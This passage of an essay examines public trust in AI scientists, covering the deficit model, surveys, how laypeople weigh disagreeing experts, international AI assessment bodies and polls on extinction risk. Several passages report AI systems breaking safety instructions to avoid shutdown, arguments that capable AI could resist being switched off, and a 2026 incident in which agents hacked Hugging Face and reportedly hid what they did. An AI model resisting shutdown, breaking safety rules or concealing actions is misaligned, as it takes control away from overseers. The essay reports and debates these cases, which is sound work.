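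Some of the farmers wrongly insisted that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl. Wynne also found them believing both that the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last and that the scientists hadn't known what they were doing, which can't both be true. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education of a book that reprinted the study, stressed that local people in such cases had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that the difficulty caused the distrust.

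The more serious problem with applying the case to AI is that the farmers had relevant expertise. Most people have no such expertise about AI in general, although an illustrator or a nurse may know better than any AI researcher how a new tool will affect their own work.

Wynne's interviews also suggest that surveys can miss distrust. The farmers seldom voiced their suspicions of Sellafield in public, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there, and Wynne thought an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows". Some of the 45 percent of Americans who neither agree nor disagree that AI scientists are trustworthy may have similar unspoken doubts.

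### From teaching to dialogue

One case study cannot show how knowledge and attitudes are related in general, so researchers usually cite a 2008 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Nick Allum and colleagues, who combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts tended to have more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was small. It varied little between countries and rather more between fields of science. The deficit model therefore contains some truth, but most of the variation in attitudes must come from something other than how many facts people know.

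By then British policy had already begun to change. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had published a report on public understanding of science. Wynne thought the report arose from scientists' worry that people could not take in "correct" messages about risk. The crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") then badly damaged confidence in official science, because ministers had assured people for years that British beef was safe. Nisbet puts the deaths from the human form of the disease at 178. In 2000 a House of Lords committee concluded in *Science and Society* that scientists should make dialogue with the public a normal part of their work, instead of only explaining their results.

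Dialogue with the public can still be a way to win its acceptance. Braun, Starkbaum and Dabrock (2015), in *Safe and Sound?*, describe four models of science communication. In the deficit model, experts inform the public in order to win acceptance. In the contextual model, they consider different audiences' knowledge and experience but still treat public opinion as a problem for experts to solve. The lay expertise model gives weight to local knowledge like the farmers', and the public engagement model gives people a part in science policy, for example through citizens' conferences. A good test of which model an organisation is really using is whether anything the public says could change what the researchers do.

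### What AI researchers think of the public

AI researchers mostly seem to hold the older deficit model of the public, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the London survey of AI researchers. The report also finds that they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they would more readily let people influence how society uses AI than what researchers choose to build.

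O'Donovan and colleagues, who analysed the same survey, found that researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares in companies, universities and the public sector agreed that most people do not understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. These two shared views are only partly convincing. Computer scientists are probably the best judges of whether a model will follow its instructions, but not of whether it will put translators out of work. The public also seems fairly well informed by the researchers' own standard, since researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often.

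When the London team asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, 5.4 percent (about 200 people) named the public's misunderstanding of it, the fifth most common answer. Another 1.6 percent were most worried about whether the experts understand AI. Only 0.1 percent (about four people) named a lack of public involvement. Researchers may still value public involvement, since the question asked only for their greatest worry.

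Not all researchers who worry about public misunderstanding of AI fear that it makes people hostile. One complained that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". If that researcher is right, those people will probably trust AI too much. Another researcher objected both to people who overhype AI and to people who see it as evil in itself. Ignorance can make people too trusting as easily as too suspicious, but the deficit model allows only for suspicion.

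Biotechnology researchers described the public in similar terms a decade earlier. Braun and colleagues interviewed 12 professors in Germany who work on biotechnology, particularly synthetic biology, which designs new biological parts and organisms. The professors thought the public saw mainly the risks of their work, and they attributed this to a lack of knowledge and to campaigners and media dominating the debate. Some valued communication as a way to win acceptance, while others felt they owed it to a society their work would affect.

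Most of them also recognised that genetic engineering offends some people's values, but didn't always know what to do about it. One professor described standing in front of a maize plant with a journalist, who asked why the professor presumed to make it better than God. The professor replied that humans had bred maize from a much smaller plant over thousands of years. That is true, but the journalist had asked what people ought to do with living things, which the history of maize doesn't settle.

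A dozen professors are too few to represent a profession, but larger studies that Braun and colleagues review suggest that such views are common. In a Pew survey, 84 percent of scientists said that the public's limited knowledge was an obstacle to its acceptance of science. A European project on genetically modified crops, which reported in 2001, found that scientists and other stakeholders tended to believe, mistakenly, that laypeople wanted innovation without any risk. Laypeople in the project's focus groups knew that there were risks and wanted them weighed against the benefits.

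### Do people who know more about AI trust it more?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, has the most detailed figures on knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The pollsters asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do, then grouped respondents by knowledge: high (12 or more correct answers, 24 percent of respondents), moderate (8 to 11, 61 percent) and low (7 or fewer, 15 percent). They then described "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them.

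| View | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Superhuman AI should come only after proof that it is safe and controllable, or never | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Superhuman AI should come through normal business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

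People who knew more found the arguments on both sides stronger and were more cautious. The 23-point gap between high and low scorers in the third row is far too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points. The published results show a similar gap for expert-level AI, with 71 percent of high scorers in the cautious group. That figure must be a misprint, because the three shares given for high scorers add up to 109 percent. A figure of about 62 percent would fit the overall total.

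The survey's results on trust in companies also contradict the deficit model. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers chose the companies developing it more often than anyone else, while high scorers preferred scientific organisations.

There are reasons to discount these results. Two of the quiz items were about whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Just under half of respondents knew about the first, and fewer knew about the second. Anyone who had heard of such behaviour gained points and also had a reason to want caution, so the quiz partly measured awareness of danger. University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* describes a review which found that researchers who are critical of AI are more likely to find that the public is worried about it, while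 enthusiasts tend to find enthusiasm. That is a good reason to be cautious about the overall totals in a campaigning group's poll, but it matters less for the difference between high and low scorers, who answered the same questions.

People who rated their own knowledge highly had different views from people who did well on the quiz. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who work in AI and 39 percent of low scorers. The people who work in AI may know things that the quiz didn't cover, but they also have more to gain. Of the people who said they knew nothing about AI, 31 percent trusted nobody for guidance on its safety, compared with about 20 percent of all adults. This is the survey's strongest evidence for the deficit model, but 26 percent of high scorers also trusted nobody.

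A survey from the summer of 2026 suggests that self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to what people know about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent of 5,154 adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48 percent right on average, while guessing every time would average 50 percent. Among people who use AI every day, 82 percent said they understood the basics, and they scored 49 percent. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more inclined to use AI, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

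Using AI does not seem to dispel worry about it either. Forty-eight percent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent in less than two years, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

Rutgers also found a change that ignorance can hardly explain. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. It is very unlikely that Democrats forgot what they knew about AI while Republicans were studying it. More probably, both responded to which politicians and companies they had come to associate with AI. (The question was about AI itself, so it doesn't show whether trust in AI scientists moved in the same way.)

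Other surveys give more support to the deficit model. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about particular risks. This fits the top two rows of the Bryson Gillette table quite well. Whether knowledge makes someone more favourable overall seems to depend on which facts they know and what the survey asks.

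### What information could change

Some common beliefs about AI are false and can harm people. A person who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a medical textbook may follow dangerous advice. Correcting that belief would make the person safer by lowering their trust in the chatbot.

ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that 40 percent of British adults did not know that leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence, and that only 21 percent thought creating it was a good idea. Telling the 40 percent about this aim would make them better informed, but it is hard to see why it would make them trust the companies more.

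A group of British citizens who learned about AI together in a research project called Public Voices in AI wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that some of them had become more optimistic and others more concerned. The group was too small to show much about the size of any effect, but if ignorance were the main cause of distrust, we would expect most of them to have become more trusting.

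The information most likely to change trust in AI scientists is about the scientists and their employers rather than the technology. People can't learn from a lesson on neural networks whether a company publishes its unfavorable test results. A record of past predictions that came true would help them judge competence, and outside checks on a company's safety claims would help them judge honesty. The Cumbrian farmers had this kind of information about the ministry. Most of it was unfavorable, though it would have been less so if the scientists had admitted their mistake about the soil.

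Some distrust would remain even if scientists had a perfect record, because it doesn't rest on a mistake. AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally, and an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator may understand exactly how it works. Some of the disagreement is also about values, since people outside the field are more likely than AI researchers to say that developers should never build systems that can feel, even though the two groups' forecasts are similar. A researcher who wants to change their minds will have to argue with them about right and wrong, and may not persuade them.

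## How people judge when AI experts disagree

Someone willing to rely on AI researchers still has to decide which of them to believe. Hardwig saw no rational way for a layperson who cannot rank experts to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to judge who is right. The novice may still have five kinds of evidence about the experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

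### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it. Much of the case for or against extinction by AI is esoteric, including claims about whether training can give a model goals that nobody intended. But a listener can still watch how the experts respond to each other's objections. If one of them has an answer every time and the other never does, the first probably knows the subject better. A quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign of knowledge, because a skilled debater can produce one without knowing much.

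One disputed claim is that people can always switch off a dangerous AI. Researchers who worry about loss of control answer that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. They can point to laboratory tests, cited in the first report of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. A sceptic can reply that the experimenters designed such tests to provoke that behaviour. A careful listener could follow the exchange this far, and perhaps notice which side runs out of answers first. Most people never hear this much of the argument, because a news story usually gives each expert's conclusion and a sentence or two of support.

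Hearing experts argue both sides may do little to settle the question for an audience. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent after it.

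Credentials help exclude people with no training, but they don help people choose between Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other, since all three shared a Turing Award for the same line of work. The award also shows that they know how to build neural networks, which is a different skill from predicting how those networks will affect the world. Goldman says an expert in the strong sense has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about a field's main questions. An expert in a weaker sense knows the evidence and what other researchers make of it. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will cause extinction. The most a layperson can ask is whether the speaker has studied the arguments on both sides, which a research prize doesn't show.

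### Counting the experts

How much weight a majority of experts deserves depends on whether its members reached their views independently. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Three independent warnings multiply the original odds by eight, to 8 to 9, or about 47 percent. If the second and third experts are only repeating the first, the listener's estimate should stay at about 18 percent.

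Goldman derives this from the rules of probability. For two experts, X and Y, the number by which their warnings multiply the odds is:

(chance that X warns if the danger is real ÷ chance that X warns if it isn't) × (chance that Y joins X if the danger is real ÷ chance that Y joins X if it isn't)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both chances in the second bracket are 100 percent, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

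A minority of experts can outweigh a majority whose members all rely on the same source. Suppose a listener starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a danger is real. Three experts warn of the danger and two say it isn't real. Each independent warning doubles the odds, and each independent reassurance halves them. If all five experts are independent, the odds end up at 2 to 9, or 18 percent. If the three who warn share a single source and the other two are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent. The listener should then be less worried than before anyone spoke, even though most of the experts were alarmed. The same reasoning would favour the alarmed experts if the reassuring ones had all relied on one source.

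AI experts are not fully independent of one another. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. Hubinger and the others who backed Coxon shared an employer, and more than a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had ties to effective altruism, whose members tend to read the same authors on AI risk. Sceptics may also share sources, because a machine learning researcher who has never looked into the risk of extinction may repeat what colleagues say about it.

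Still, experts with these ties don't all simply repeat one another. LeCun disagrees with his two old colleagues about extinction, so their shared background did not determine their views. Goldman also notes that an expert who learns of a claim from another can still add evidence, if he looks for flaws in the other's reasons and would have rejected the claim had they been bad. Bengio says he took the danger seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, though he had heard the arguments for years. That makes his agreement stronger evidence than that of someone who never doubted them. So an open letter with a thousand signatures is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but much weaker than a thousand independent opinions.

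### Interests and track records

Goldman thinks a novice may justifiably trust an expert who has no reason to distort the truth over one who does. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Evidence of such interests is less useful in the AI debate, because both sides have something to gain. Company researchers own shares, while the grants and jobs of many safety researchers depend on other people taking the danger seriously. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect, because the colleagues a novice might consult for a second opinion would have it too.

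Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. In the year 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street will be able to tell. A novice who sees someone get such predictions right again and again can infer that the person knows something special, without understanding how. Several dated predictions about AI have now reached that stage:

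| Prediction | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | 2016 | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists |
| LeCun: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year |
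| Christiano: less than an 8% chance that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025 |
| Median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel: the best AI score on FrontierMath will be 75% in 2030 | 2025 | The best score was already 88% in 2026 |

The last outcome comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which also notes that the Olympiad result came much earlier than many experts had predicted. Hinton was too early in predicting that AI would replace a profession, and LeCun underestimated language models. Both mathematics forecasts were too cautious. One occurrence of an event given an 8 percent chance is weak evidence against the forecast, but the errors on mathematics suggest that listeners should give less weight to experts who are confident that a given ability is decades away.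 A handful of famous predictions is still a poor sample, because people remember the striking ones and forget the rest. A proper record would include all of a forecaster's predictions.

A good record of predicting AI progress would not show that someone can predict extinction. Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but is among those who fear loss of control, so the speed of progress and the danger are separate questions. Forecasts of extinction won't produce a useful track record either, because nobody could check them after an extinction and survival is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one expert gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1 percent. Survival is 90 percent likely on the first view and 99 percent likely on the second, so if humanity survives the decade, that favours the second expert by a ratio of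 only 1.1 to 1.

Some philosophers doubt that novices can do even this well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that in some cases weighing the experts does not reliably lead to a better justified judgement. Extinction by AI looks like one of these cases. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, arguing that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, so we cannot assume that their opinions are more likely to be true. That is too sweeping for AI, since experts were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, even though the experts underestimated AI.

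### What the experts dispute

People who cannot decide which experts to believe can still find out what the experts disagree about. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and power.

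Overall, 35 percent of respondents agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 51 percent expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Forty-three percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, yet 77 percent said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so a researcher who thinks the risks are overstated may still want colleagues to work on them.

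Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

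The claim that AI researchers dismiss catastrophic risks because they know too little about them is the deficit model applied to researchers instead of the public. Researchers who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, just as people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it. The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

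A few people may have produced much of this correlation. The published percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. A rough calculation from these averages gives a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with this statement, which is stronger than the correlation for familiarity.

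Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI, and another was a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and which passage people read made little difference. One short passage can't cover a whole literature, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

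The best-known experts on each side have heard the other side's arguments. Bengio and Hinton start from the fact that companies train modern AI systems by rewarding results rather than writing out their goals, and cannot reliably tell what goals a system has learned. Hinton argues that a system able to set its own subgoals will find that gaining more control helps with almost any of them, and that one much cleverer than people could talk them out of switching it off. Their case does not require a precise probability. In the press release for the UN panel's July 2026 report, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On this argument, builders should have to show that a system is safe when a mistake might be irreversible. But science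 cannot give such a guarantee for many technologies that people accept, so listeners still need some idea of how large the risk is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of extinction by AI. They argue that there are no past cases or tested theory from which to calculate it, so governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a model can do from the power that people give it. Businesses, hospitals and courts adopt new technology slowly, partly because they are liable when it fails, and this gives society time to notice problems. Engineers can also control a model without relying on it to behave well, by limiting its permissions, monitoring what it does and using other AI systems to defend against it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures,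 such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when something goes wrong.

LeCun argues that an intelligent system need not wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into a machine. He also thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, because they learn from text without understanding the physical world. Engineers could, he thinks, build later systems with safety limits among their basic objectives. Bengio, however, is worried about the systems that companies are building now.

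OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, giving both sides a real case to argue over. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation", which is close to LeCun's view. It also raises a graver concern, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. These explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions. If poor containment was the whole problem, better containment should prevent such incidents even as agents improve, whereas more capable agents should keep finding ways around containment if their goals are also at fault. Laypeople will be able to see which happens.

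### What disagreement does to an audience

Psychologists and political scientists have studied the effects of expert disagreement mostly on topics other than AI, such as climate change and health. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen described different levels of scientific agreement to Americans. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy.

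The way journalists present a dispute can exaggerate it. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told people how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some of them also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who did saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling the lopsided issues from the evenly split ones, even though they had the full count. A news programme that invites one alarmed AI researcher and one calm one probably has a similar effect, whatever the balance of opinion in the field.

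Telling people about a consensus can change their beliefs, but usually not by much. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 10,000 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. People who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of that agreement. They also became slightly more convinced and slightly more worried, but no more supportive of public action.

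Telling people about doctors' consensus on COVID-19 vaccines led more of them to get vaccinated. In the Czech Republic, about 90 percent of doctors trusted the vaccines, but members of the public most often guessed that only half did. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a random half of their sample the true figure. The vaccination rate in that half was about 4 percentage points higher than in the other, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study.

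Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust in scientists less than they might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty about a figure, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range.

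These results may not fully carry over to AI. The consensus messages worked by correcting people's underestimates of how far experts agreed. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on extinction, so a campaign that claimed one would mislead people, and would probably damage trust once they found out. A campaign could honestly report a narrower agreement, for example that most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as long as it also disclosed how few people had answered. The uncertainty experiments are encouraging for researchers who would rather give a range than a single figure. But the ranges in those experiments came from measurements, and readers might react differently to a range of guesses about extinction.

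### Two bodies that try to state what is agreed

Two international bodies now try to save the public, and especially governments, from having to compare experts one by one. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits within the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Bengio chairs it. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed, as Bengio (2026) notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments therefore choose the advisers, but Bengio and the experts decide what the report says. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the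 advisers' contribution to a shorter update as technical feedback only.

The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* states that the rules for the Safety Report require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The interim edition of May 2024 did so on topics including large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism, as Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* noted. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. This approach can show readers which questions are open, and that is often more useful than a compromise that hides them.

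The UN's scientific panel is newer and has a broader remit, which includes education, jobs and human rights but excludes military uses of AI. The UN Secretary-General recommended its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because of links to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

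That request mattered because the resolution that created the panel left its working rules undefined, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which protects its political standing but slows it down, and its main assessments come six or seven years apart. The AI panel reports every year without government approval. But four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies, so it is not wholly separate from the industry.

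The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face incident in September, and plans its next annual report for May 2027. Its mandate covers disagreement as well as consensus, but a disclaimer in the July report states only that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. The disclaimer does not give the number of members who doubt a particular finding. The September brief contains the panel's strongest language about loss of control, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Even so, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

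Forty experts can also agree on a definition without noticing that its wording is disputable and makes some things harder to say. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that governments may copy this omission into their policies.

The two bodies' conclusions are only partly independent. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's July report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for its warning that evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on. The panel's other 39 members could have rejected that warning, so their agreement adds some support, but less than an assessment that didn't draw on the Safety Report would.

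It is unclear how many people have heard of either body. Both write mainly for governments. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. Most people who learn of the findings will do so through the news, where a journalist may well quote Bengio alongside LeCun.

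## What scientists' warnings have done to public opinion

Most people hear AI scientists' warnings through the news, and several warnings came within days of one another in September 2026. Polls that month found most Americans worried that AI could threaten human survival. But much of this worry was older than the warnings. Pollsters had been recording it since 2023, and the answers to one question they asked in both March and September 2026 barely changed.

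### From the signatories to the headlines

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The list of signatories was impressive, but it didn't show whether a given signatory thought extinction was likely or just worth guarding against.

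In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the next big statement, which went much further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people from well outside science, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the three companies did not sign. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since someone can want governments to take the risk of extinction seriously without wanting a ban.

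By September 2026, company leaders were also asking for a slowdown. Days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the top American AI companies to slow down together. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

That headline overstates the poll's findings. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The "terrified" majority therefore includes everyone who called the risk moderate, and they may not have been terrified. The word "now" also implies that opinion had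 changed, which a single poll can't show.

Other headlines were accurate but selective. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) led with the most dramatic result of a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, in which 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked in the same poll which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Anyone who read only the headline would probably picture AI agents acting on their own, the danger fewer people chose.

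### How worried people were before September 2026

In early April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI research, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. Some readers objected that the poll had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made respondents more pessimistic. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 people, leaving out those earlier questions, and again found 46 percent.

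The second poll also covered eight other ways humanity might end. AI ranked fifth in concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, only 43 percent were concerned, fewer than for several of the individual causes. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear war will end humanity should be concerned that humanity will end. Naming a danger evidently prompts some people to express a worry they otherwise would not.

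Similar inconsistencies appear in a survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which began the day after the call to ban superintelligence. Its 1,770 respondents judged whether various predictions would come true "at some point in the future". Fifty-three percent thought it likely that AI "will destroy humanity", and 63 percent that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. But 61 percent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The last two figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents must have called both predictions likely.

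In the same survey, 47 percent expected AI's effect to be mostly negative, fewer than the 53 percent who thought it would probably destroy humanity. This is partly because people could answer "not sure" to the question about its effect, and 13 percent did. The answers to the predictions add up to 100 percent without a "not sure", so people with no opinion apparently had to choose one of the other answers.

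A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 produced a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These are the main results on the subject, in order of date:

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | How likely is AI to end humanity? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
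| October 2025 | Will AI destroy humanity at some point? | 53% likely |
| May–June 2026 | Will humanity go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Mid-September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Late September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The differences in the last column are far more likely to come mostly from the wording of the questions than from fear of extinction halving in the first part of 2026 and then nearly tripling over the summer. People can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. A question with similarly soft wording produced a similar figure in August 2023, when 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday pose a threat to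 the existence of the human race, according to a brief report by a Miami radio station, WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

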